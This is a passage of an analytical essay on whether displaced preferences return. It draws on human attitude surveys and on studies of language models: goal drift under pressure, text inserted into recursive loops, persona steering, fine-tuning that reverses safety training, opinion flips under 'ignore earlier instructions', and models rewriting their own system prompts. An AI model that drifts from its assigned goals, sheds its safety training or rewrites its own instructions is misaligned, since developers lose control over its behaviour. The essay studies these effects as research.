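Qian also claims that the world supplies a target for beliefs but none for goals. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the evidence from enough tosses will pull any reasonable estimate towards 0.6, but no such fact determines what an agent ought to want. He concludes that an agent can learn beliefs from the world, whereas goals change only through control or selection. He compares this to the gap that the philosopher David Hume saw between "is" and "ought".

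However, selection favours some goals over others, as in Norman's games. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, trace human patience and attitudes to risk to the conditions of hunting and gathering. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, study people who cannot see each other's preferences but tend to meet others like themselves. Among these people, selection favours a mixture of selfishness and doing what would be right if everyone did it.

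Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, even derive an exact target. In their model, copies of an AI system either help people, which costs a fraction c of their growth, or put everything into making more copies. In each generation there is a probability p that a failure hits all copies at once. Suppose that people then restore only the copies that helped. If a share f of the copies help, the population multiplies by a factor proportional to f after a failure and to 1 − cf otherwise. Growth compounds, so selection favours the f that maximises

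p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − cf),

which is f = p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, this is 0.4. A system whose copies help 40 per cent of the time eventually outnumbers all others, whatever their initial shares.

If a target is just a state the system returns to under its law of motion, the world supplies targets for some goals, and Qian's claim is too strong. But an estimate of 0.3 for the coin is wrong, whereas a system that helps 10 per cent of the time grows more slowly without having made a mistake. Selection also need not favour agents that aim at fitness. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) shows that when agents can observe each other's preferences, the population does not converge to agents who maximise their own fitness. Qian's claim therefore holds as a claim about what agents ought to want, but not as a prediction of what they will come to want.

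The share that selection favours also changes with the environment. In Lo and Zhao's model, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if copies can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, and to zero if they can do so about two-fifths as well. People could hold the share at 0.8 by restricting systems that help less. But Lo and Zhao point out that once such restrictions end, selection gradually brings the share back to whatever level the environment then favours.

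## Human attitudes measured over several years

In 2006 about 35 per cent of American adults wanted marijuana to be legal, and less than ten years later nearly 60 per cent did. Some people had changed their minds, but older opponents had also died and younger supporters had reached adulthood. Sociologists call this second process cohort replacement, and it changes a population in much the same way as selection among agents with fixed preferences. To find out whether a displaced attitude returns, researchers need a panel survey, in which they question the same people several times.

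### What a third interview adds

Suppose someone rates their support for a policy at 4 out of 10 and, two years later, at 6. Two interviews can't show whether the change will last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two laws of motion that make different predictions for a third interview. If yₜ is a person's answer in interview t and vₜ is the effect of whatever has influenced them since the last one, the laws are

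active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ
settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so every change persists until something else changes the answer. This is random drift, with a multiplier of 1. If someone answers 4 in the first interview and 6 in the second, the best forecast for the third is 6, and knowing the first answer doesn't improve it.

Under settled dispositions, a person has a fixed baseline U, and the effect of each influence is gone by the next interview, so the multiplier is 0. The 4 and the 6 are then equally good evidence about U, and their order doesn't matter. If we know nothing else, the best forecast is 5. (Someone who also knows the population's average would move the forecast towards it.)

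Kiley and Vaisey combine the two forecasts in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. Pure updating gives φ = 1, and settled dispositions give φ = 0.5. For example, if people's baselines have a variance of 1 and temporary influences add a variance of 0.5, each earlier answer gets a weight of 0.4, so φ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. If people answer at random, β is 0 and φ is meaningless.

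### Which answers change for good

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to three panels of the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. The panels covered 2006–2010, 2008–2012 and 2010–2014, each with three interviews. For each of 183 items, they checked whether letting φ vary improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. It did not for 75 items, about 40 per cent, so these showed no sign of updating. The other 108 showed some updating, but usually not much, since most estimates of φ across all the items lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

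One item asks whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 is higher than that of three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would repeat their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. People who change their minds permanently all repeat their new answer, so if there are P of them, P + (257 − P)/2 = 147, which gives P = 37, or under 2 per cent of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there are about 18, which is half of what their own reasoning implies. If they counted the same way elsewhere, their overall figures (under 1 per cent for most items and never above 5) should roughly double too.

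Changes tended to last where something outside the person helped to maintain them. For example, someone who starts going to church or to a bar makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun usually keeps it. Changes of political party lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. All six items on gay rights showed updating, in a period when leading politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. More than half of the items on gender, family, race, sex, civil liberties and confidence in institutions showed no updating.

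Age made a consistent difference for only 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. On most of these, younger people updated more, and for social trust and political ideology there was no evidence of updating after age 30. Older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

### Longer panels and smaller questions

Vaisey and Kiley then tried a second method, described in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). It uses the pattern of all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of these and a model of active updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar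 favoured updating in all three panels, and these items concern what people do or own rather than their opinions.

*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) describes a 2023 study by Lersch, which used panels lasting from 3 to 36 years and included a model that let each person's attitude follow its own straight line over time. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 items, a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112, and a pure updating model fitted best for none. Lersch concluded that adults change persistently, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

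Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree mainly because they ask whether people change at all, when the useful question is how much. They analysed 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and set aside short-term fluctuations. Of the remaining variation, lasting change during the survey accounted for a median of 9.4 per cent and never more than 26 per cent. Differences that already existed between people accounted for the rest. When they left out each person's last interview, the share due to change usually fell, so longer observation reveals more lasting change. But the analysis represents lasting change as a straight line, which is a poor way to detect a return to an earlier attitude. If an attitude rises for five years and then falls back for five, the best line through it is flat, and the whole rise and fall counts as fluctuation.

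Some researchers still reject the view that values change little during adulthood. *The malleability of cultural values* uses panel data and repeated surveys of different people to argue that in Western societies they change substantially.

An average change also doesn't show how many people changed, by how much or in which direction. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) writes the average change as the product of the share of people who changed, the size of their changes and the balance between upward and downward moves. An average rise of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that half the population rose by 0.2 or that a tenth rose by 1. It could also mean that a fifth moved by 1, three-quarters of them upwards and a quarter downwards.

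Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million possible processes for the marijuana item. The 911 that best matched the real answers ranged from small changes in many people to large changes in a few. They then generated artificial data in which they knew who had really changed, and tried to identify these people from their answers. With three interviews, they typically found 43 per cent of them when simulating the marijuana item and 36 per cent when simulating an abortion item. With 17 interviews, in a simulation of attitudes to spending on immigration control, they found 61 per cent. This is a serious obstacle to measuring return, because researchers can't check whether displaced people go back to their baselines without knowing who they are.

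### Errors that look like a restoring force

If someone ticks the wrong box in the second interview and the right one in the third, their attitude appears to leave its baseline and return, although it never changed. Measurement error therefore pushes φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge.

We can work out how strong this effect is. Suppose attitudes drift with no restoring force. Let A be their variance across people at the first interview, q the variance that drift adds between interviews, and e the variance of the errors in people's answers. The regression weights then give

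φ = (Aq + Ae + qe)/(Aq + 2Ae + qe).

Without errors, φ is 1. With errors, the first answer becomes useful again because it helps average out the error in the second. The table uses A = 1, q = 0.1 and, in rows with errors, e = 0.5. In the third row, baselines have a variance of 1 and temporary influences a variance of 0.5. In the last row, baselines and displacements contribute equally to the variance.

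| How attitudes really move | Errors in the answers | φ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change persists | no | 1 | 1 |
| Every change persists | yes | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Changes disappear before the next interview | no | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Changes halve every 20 years | no | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the second row, nobody is pulled back to a baseline, yet φ is in the same range as for most General Social Survey items. Drift this fast is unlikely for most attitudes, since it would typically move a person by about 0.7 standard deviations in ten years, far more than Lersch found. But slower drift is even harder to detect. With q = 0.01, φ falls to 0.51, which could be distinguished from 0.5 in few surveys. Attitudes on the items that showed no sign of updating could therefore still be drifting slowly.

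The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which the test would classify a slow return to baseline as almost pure updating. Every attitude in this row has a baseline and a restoring force, but the force removes only 7 per cent of a displacement by the next interview, two years later, and 13 per cent by the one after that. A φ near 0.5 is evidence against large lasting changes, and a φ near 1 is evidence against a quick return, but neither establishes what happens over a lifetime.

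Researchers can try to estimate the errors and correct for them. However, Long argues in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* (2025) that a widely used correction rests on doubtful assumptions and may exaggerate how stable people's media habits are. Errors can also be constant. If a person always overstates their support for a policy, the overstatement becomes part of U. Vaisey and Kiley note that three interviews can't separate this overstatement from a real difference between people without further assumptions.

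### Values before and during the pandemic

Kiley and Vaisey's test misses a shock that moves everyone's answers equally, because the constant α absorbs it. Researchers can study such a shock by comparing average answers before and after it. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) measured the values of Australian adults in 2017, 2018 and 2019, then again in April 2020, with 2,321 people, and in November and December 2020, with 1,442. The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad groups of values.

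| Group of values | April 2020 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation (order, safety, tradition) | rose | stayed above the earlier level |
| Openness to change (independence, novelty) | fell | partly recovered |
| Self-transcendence (care for others and nature) | no change | fell |
| Self-enhancement (success, dominance) | no change | no change |

These changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic. Openness recovered unevenly. Daniel and colleagues explain in their own summary that independence and intellectual pursuits regained importance, but pleasure and enjoyment did not. The pre-pandemic level may also be the wrong baseline for judging the recovery. They describe all four groups as stable before the pandemic, but the University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* reports that openness was already declining and then declined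 faster. If openness would have kept declining anyway, it recovered more than a comparison with 2019 suggests.

*Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* measured the values of German students four times. The average priority of the environment and nature rose from −17.1 at the first measurement to −11.8 at the third, about a third of a standard deviation, and returned to −17.3 at the fourth. The priority of family and partner fell from 12.7 to 7.8 between the second and third measurements, also about a third of a standard deviation, and then recovered about half of the loss. The study was cross-sectional, so these figures are for successive groups of students and can't show that any individual's values returned to their earlier levels.

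*How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) compared the values of 85 Slovenian business students before, during and after lockdown. All four groups of values became less important to the students during lockdown, including conservation, which had risen in Australia. Self-transcendence and conservation returned close to their earlier levels after lockdown. The sample is small, and the fall in all four groups at once may partly reflect how the students used the rating scale during lockdown.

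### When the environment does the restoring

Even a real return doesn't show that the restoring force is inside the person. People who simply adapt to their circumstances will also recover their old values if those circumstances come back, like von Weizsäcker's consumer when the original basket is restored. In Slovenia, the end of lockdown alone could have produced the return. In Australia, the last measurement came during the pandemic, and Daniel and colleagues suggest that social distancing may have kept the changes in place. Their data therefore cover people's response to a continuing disturbance, but not what happened after it ended.

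The same problem affects the settled attitudes in the General Social Survey. Let x be an attitude and s the value that a person's surroundings encourage, with x′ = −k(x − s). As long as s is constant, we can't distinguish it from a personal baseline. We can tell them apart only if the surroundings change permanently. An attitude with its own baseline would then return to its old value, while an adaptive one would settle at the new s. Vaisey and Kiley accept that settled attitudes might change durably if circumstances did, but think circumstances rarely change enough.

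The survey contains one clear example of a permanent change in surroundings. For confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, φ was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, in which the president changed between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, when Barack Obama was president throughout. But in the earlier panel the question came to refer to different people, so the answers could change permanently even if everyone kept judging presidents by the same standards.

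### Answers and preferences

A preference ranks options, but many survey answers also depend on other things. Suppose someone wants the government to spend 100 billion dollars a year on health. They will say that it spends too little when the budget is 80 billion and too much when it is 120 billion. If the budget rises from 80 to 120 billion and stays there, their answer changes permanently but their preference does not. A preference can also change while the answer stays the same, as when a person's support for a policy weakens considerably but they still answer "agree".

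Reported behaviour can also change while the preference stays the same. A person may stop going to church because they have moved house or fallen ill, and still prefer to go. Other answers may not express a settled preference, since people sometimes make up an opinion during the interview, and then there may be no preference state to displace. Kiley and Vaisey found that answers about racial stereotypes were so inconsistent from one interview to the next that it was hard to call them either settled or updating.

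Ratings of broad values come closer to the weights in a utility function, because people state how important different goals are to them, and the ratings have some connection with later choices. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed people in the summer and again in November 2020. The averages did not change, but individuals differed significantly in how much their values changed, and people whose income had fallen were more likely to attach greater importance to conservation. Increases in conservation and openness values predicted behaviour that expressed those values. With only two measurements, both during the pandemic, the study can't show whether these changes lasted.

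## Language models displaced by conversation, training and self-editing

Researchers who study human attitudes have to wait for an event such as an election or a pandemic to shift those attitudes. With a language model, they can apply the disturbance themselves, run the model again without it and compare the results. They can also restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like.

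That state consists of the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any text. The context is the text it is responding to, including the conversation so far. A conversation changes only the context, and further training changes only the weights. A model that edits its own instructions changes text that is included in every later context. Nobody can observe a model's preferences directly, so each study measures a substitute, such as word probabilities or answers to survey questions. Most of the models below are small or more than a year old, and results may differ for the strongest current models.

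Many of these studies look for bounded drift, which is weaker than return, since even a random walk between fixed limits is bounded.

### Drift in a conversation

A user who asks for formal summaries may find ten messages later that the model has become chatty. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such drift builds up for as long as the conversation lasts. They compared several models with a reference, GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn they computed D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's and the reference's probabilities for the next word. D is zero if the probabilities are identical. If only two words are possible, and the tested model gives the first a probability of 0.9 where the reference gives it 0.1, D is 1.76.

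Their law of motion is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is the systematic change that the model produces by itself, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. A built-in return would come from g. A return that somebody else brings about belongs to δ.

In one task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the requests for informality grew stronger with each message. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, at a simulated shop or airline. Divergence (D) fluctuated but did not keep growing in either task. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from one turn to the next. The multiplier is 1 + b, and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b.

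| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Multiplier | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues read the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force. But a slope of −1 would also appear if nothing were ever displaced. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around 15, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one and a low value by a higher one, and the fitted slope would be −1 on average over a long series. Measurement error creates the same illusion in panel surveys.

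Each line also seems to be fitted to only the seven changes in one eight-turn series, since the rank correlations reported with the fits are all values that seven points can produce. A pure random walk of that length typically gives a slope of roughly −0.6, so a series with no restoring force would look as if it had one. The last row of the table, taken literally, describes an unstable equilibrium, because a multiplier of −1.44 makes every displacement overshoot and grow.

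Reminders helped in the customer task, where they reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised the alignment scores that another model gave the responses. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for two models but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B one, despite the paper's claim of a consistent reduction. Dongre and colleagues give an example in which the 8B model wrote 170 and then 160 words against a limit of 130, then 125 after a reminder restated the limit. That return was an effect of the reminder, δ. To test for a built-in return, they would have had to stop pushing for informality and wait without giving the model any reminders.

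Their results are therefore evidence that divergence stays bounded over a few turns, but not that the model returns after a push. They are even weaker evidence about preferences, because two models can pursue the same goal in different words. A divergence of 15 or 20 is so large that much of it probably reflects ordinary differences between Llama and GPT-4.1. A model can also stay at a constant distance from the reference without settling, as the circling preference does.

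Two studies of simulated stock trading come closer to measuring a preference, since the agents had to weigh profit against carbon emissions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave language models one goal and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. All of them drifted from the original goal, and they drifted more the longer they had worked towards the other. Stating the original goal more forcefully at the start reduced the drift considerably.

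*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resisted displacement better in the same setting, but that their own past actions could still displace them. Agents spent 15 steps maximising profit. The experimenters then rewrote the instructions at the top of the context to demand lower emissions, but left the record of the earlier steps in place. Model families differed greatly in how far they kept to the old goal over the next ten steps. The record of past choices works here like von Weizsäcker's habits, except that an experimenter could delete it.

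### How long a push lasts

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and, at only one step, inserted a passage written to look like a natural continuation. He then sorted the texts into clusters of similar content and checked whether the run ended in the same cluster as a matching run without the insertion.

Inserting about 40 tokens, or 30 words, was enough to make half of the pairs of runs disagree. But two runs without any insertion disagreed 35 per cent of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Even a 400-token insertion raised disagreement only about 32 percentage points above this baseline. Counting every disagreement as an effect of the insertion would therefore greatly overstate that effect.

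The effect lasted more often when the loop kept its full history. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 per cent of runs left their old cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end, but only about 16 per cent stayed in the cluster the insertion had moved them to. With the full history, the share of runs that left their old cluster and stayed outside it reached 50 per cent for insertions of about 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent for insertions of 1,500.

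Some of the pushed runs returned, but forgetting explains much of this. With limited memory, the inserted text dropped out of the context 10 to 15 steps later, whereas with full memory it stayed, so in a sense the push never ended. The memory limit also deletes the original text, so forgetting isn't a restoring force towards it. Kaplanski points out that a loop with limited memory would be harder to correct once it had drifted.

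He also warns against treating the clusters as proven basins of attraction. Very large insertions at first seemed to move runs into less stable clusters, as the share of runs that stayed in their new cluster fell from 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens to 32 per cent at 2,000. About half of this dip arose because he had identified the new cluster while the context was still mostly inserted text. After another 50 steps, the dip had shrunk by 73 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In any case, the clusters describe a text's subject and style, and a model can change the subject without changing its preferences.

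How long the effect of a push lasts also depends on the kind of push. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, found that preferences planted in a small Llama model were still present in every run ten turns later, while planted personas faded from 90 to 10 per cent.

### A default character on a loose tether

Companies train most chat models to speak as a helpful assistant, though the models can play many other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Anthropic, measured how far three open models moved from this default. The team recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes, while the models played 275 roles such as *consultant*, *ghost* and *bard*. They then subtracted the average activations of these roles from those of the default assistant. This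 gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could place any response.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the nature of AI.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next response, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, a model that has drifted in an emotional conversation should come back when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. The user's request would cause the return, much as the end of lockdown may have done for the Slovenian students. The evidence isn't conclusive,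 because messages within a conversation resemble each other and users respond to what the model has said. An abrupt change of subject would be a cleaner test.

Lu and colleagues also built a correction, which they call activation capping. When the position of the current activations on the axis falls below a fixed threshold, set near the assistant's typical value, the procedure raises it to the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the position unchanged. Applying it in several layers of the network at every word cut by nearly 60 per cent the harmful responses to prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering the model's scores on four tests of ability.

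Capping has all three parts of a restoring force on goals, but it restrains movement in only one direction along one axis. That axis also measures resemblance to a character, not what the character wants. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on this axis, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

The clearest evidence that a model can return by itself, without an outside intervention such as capping, comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed a model's activations towards an irrelevant subject while it was answering a question. Even as the pushing continued, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question. When they switched off 26 internal features associated with this behaviour, the model made repeated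 attempts at an answer 25 per cent less often, which suggests that part of the mechanism lies in those features.

The model did return after a deliberate push, even though the pressure continued. This was rare, at 3.8 per cent, and smaller models did it less often. The model returned to the question in its context, so it recovered a task, not a set of values. McKenzie and colleagues add that the same tendency could undo a helpful intervention, since the model cannot distinguish it from an unhelpful one.

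### Fine-tuned models and their earlier behaviour

Developers pre-train a language model on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. Unless someone trains the model further, its weights stay where fine-tuning left them, like a state under x′ = 0.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuned models as elastic, meaning that a little training in the opposite direction quickly moves them back towards their pre-trained behaviour.

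Their first experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier version of itself more easily than it moves to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained the later versions on answers written by the earlier ones, and the earlier versions on answers written by the later ones. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset, going from the third version to the first gave a loss of 0.167, against 0.235 for the reverse. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

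The comparison has a weakness, because the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier versions wrote simpler answers, any model would have a lower loss on them, whether or not it was being pulled back.

The second experiment measured what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers in one task and favourable film reviews in the other), and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

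Part of this would happen without any pull from pre-training. Suppose every 100 negative examples move a safety score halfway to zero. A model at 0.9 then loses 0.45 and a model at 0.6 loses 0.30, and both declines slow as the scores approach zero, the value that the negative examples train the model toward. But under this rule the model that starts higher always stays higher, whereas Ji and colleagues report that the models with more positive training ended up with worse scores. So either something besides the negative examples affected them, or the score leaves out part of the model's state.

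Ji and colleagues favour an explanation based on dataset size. They treat a model as a compressor of its training texts and derive that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that older dataset's size. If pre-training used 1,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches further under the same force. The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another.

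*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the idea as a restoring force that pulls the model towards its pre-trained state and grows as fine-tuning moves the model further from it. On this account, most of the reversion comes from new examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have said.

If the restoring force exists, it would work against safety training by pulling a model back towards the behaviour it picked up from pre-training text, which developers added that training to change. Developers would need to make the aligned behaviour an equilibrium with its own basin of attraction, and Ji and colleagues think that present methods make only superficial changes. Their results show that training a model in one direction makes a small amount of training in the opposite direction very effective, but not that a model goes back without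 further training.

### Stated values through several stages of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express during training. They asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set these opinions early. One Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 when it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions. In both cases it moved towards the opinions most common in the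 data, although neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions.

Developers usually continue with preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers. With popular datasets, this changed the opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, though support for action on climate change rose by up to 0.27 under one method. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style rather than opinion.

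To check this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. The outcome then depended on the training method. PPO left the opinions almost unchanged, probably because it subtracts a penalty equal to β times the model's divergence from a reference model. This penalty is an explicit restoring force, and training settles at a compromise between the reference model and the reward. In theory, the trained model's odds of giving an answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the answer's advantage in reward. If the reference model opposes a policy 40 per cent of the time and opposing it earns 1 more in reward, the trained model will oppose it 42 per cent of the time with β = 10 and 64 per cent with β = 1. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found less drift with a larger β.

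The penalty applies only during training. If a later stage uses the shifted model as its reference, nothing pulls the values back to where they were before the first stage.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately displaced a Llama model's opinions, using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. They varied the share of each party's answers in the training data to produce eleven versions of the model, from one that almost always gave the Republican answer to one that almost always gave the Democratic one. They then trained all eleven further to try to remove the displacement.

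A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version to an even split, wherever it had started. This is how a contraction behaves, with the data as the fixed reference. With DPO, a common method of preference optimisation, balanced data left each version close to where it was. Under DPO, an extreme version reached an even split only when the new data clearly favoured the other side. The same opinion can therefore be easy or hard to displace, depending on the training method the developer chooses.

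Liu and colleagues also found that models with similar opinions can react very differently to a further push. The table shows Llama models that all leaned Democratic after two stages of training. A flip is a change from the Democratic to the Republican answer.

| Leaning after the first stage | Flips when told to ignore earlier instructions | Flips when the last training update is scaled down |
|---|---|---|
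| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The formerly Republican models were the hardest to move with an instruction and the easiest to move by weakening their latest training. The survey answers therefore don't capture the whole preference state, since the weights retain traces of the first training stage. Scaling down the last update brings many of the old answers back, but only because the researchers partly undid the push.

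These survey answers are closer to preferences than word probabilities are, because they at least express a view. But they share the weaknesses of human survey answers, and a model's choice between two written options may tell us little about what it would do as an agent.

### Models that edit their own instructions

Theorems about ideal agents suggest that a maximiser would refuse to rewrite its goals. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave real language models the much weaker power to rewrite their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Stroganov asked the model to improve itself in some runs, asked it to make itself happier in others, and set no goal in others.

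The study had 54 runs, nine for each of six models, and each run was normally limited to 20 versions. Stroganov later checked a sample of changes made in the self-improvement runs. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old and the new prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which.

| Model | Runs that stopped by choice | Average final version | New answer better | Old answer better | No reliable difference |
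|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov describes stopping as convergence, but it differs from convergence to an attractor because whatever prompt the model has when it stops becomes an equilibrium. Claude Sonnet stopped in all three of its happiness runs, and its final prompts ranged from 8 to 203 words even though every run started from an empty prompt.

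GPT-4o can keep rewriting a prompt while its behaviour stays the same. Stroganov let one of its runs continue to version 101, and the text was still changing. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new each time. One revision replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering" and kept the same eight sections. The model couldn't reliably tell the resulting answers apart in any of the 20 comparisons. The wording can therefore drift freely, like the chess robot's preferences about go.

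Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the rewritten prompts of all six models, and in the long GPT-4o run the stated values persisted even as the vocabulary changed. But in one happiness run Grok renamed itself Lumen and kept the new name, and GPT-4o stopped mentioning in its happiness prompts that it was an AI.

Stroganov cautions that this measures the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. GPT-4o could change the words without changing its answers, and a model might keep the word "honesty" while becoming less honest. The recurring values support boundedness at most. They may recur because the weights never changed, so the same trained model wrote every version and could put its usual values back each time. That would be a restoring force with a fixed reference. Stroganov didn't test for it, which would require inserting a foreign value into the prompt, letting the model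 continue editing and seeing whether it removed the insertion.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, set a limit on drift and enforced it. They had Qwen3-8B improve its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering over up to 20 cycles. After each cycle they computed a drift index from changes in the text's meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistics. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three areas, below the limit of 0.44. Scores rose by 18 per cent in programming, 17 per cent in mathematics and 4 per cent in truthfulness.

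However, their system halts a task as soon as the index passes 0.44, and a random walk halted the same way would also stay below that limit. The limit lets a developer stop a run before it goes further, but it doesn't pull the model back or show where it would have gone. The index was still rising on average, with a fitted slope of 0.05, although it was flat or falling in 121 of the 189 tasks. It is also unclear how many tasks converged, since Sahoo and colleagues give the share as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

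## Which notions survive when preferences have no natural space

GPT-4o rewrote its own instructions a hundred times while its answers stayed much the same. Its preferences drifted if the preference state is the text of the instructions, but barely changed if the state is the model's behavior. The same problem arises for every agent, because preferences have no natural space. The chess and checkers robot avoided it only because a single number, w, described everything about its goal that could change.

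### Five descriptions of one agent

Suppose a robot can play chess, checkers or go and prefers them in that order. We could describe its preferences with an ordering of outcomes, a utility function or a reward function, which scores each step so that the robot tries to collect a high total. We could also use its policy, which determines its action in every situation, or the weights of the neural network that computes the policy. The same change can be large in one description and absent from another.

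| What happens | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All utilities grow a thousandfold | utility function | ordering, policy |
| Checkers and go swap places in the ranking | ordering | actions while chess is available |
| The robot finds a better way to win at chess | policy | ordering, utility function |
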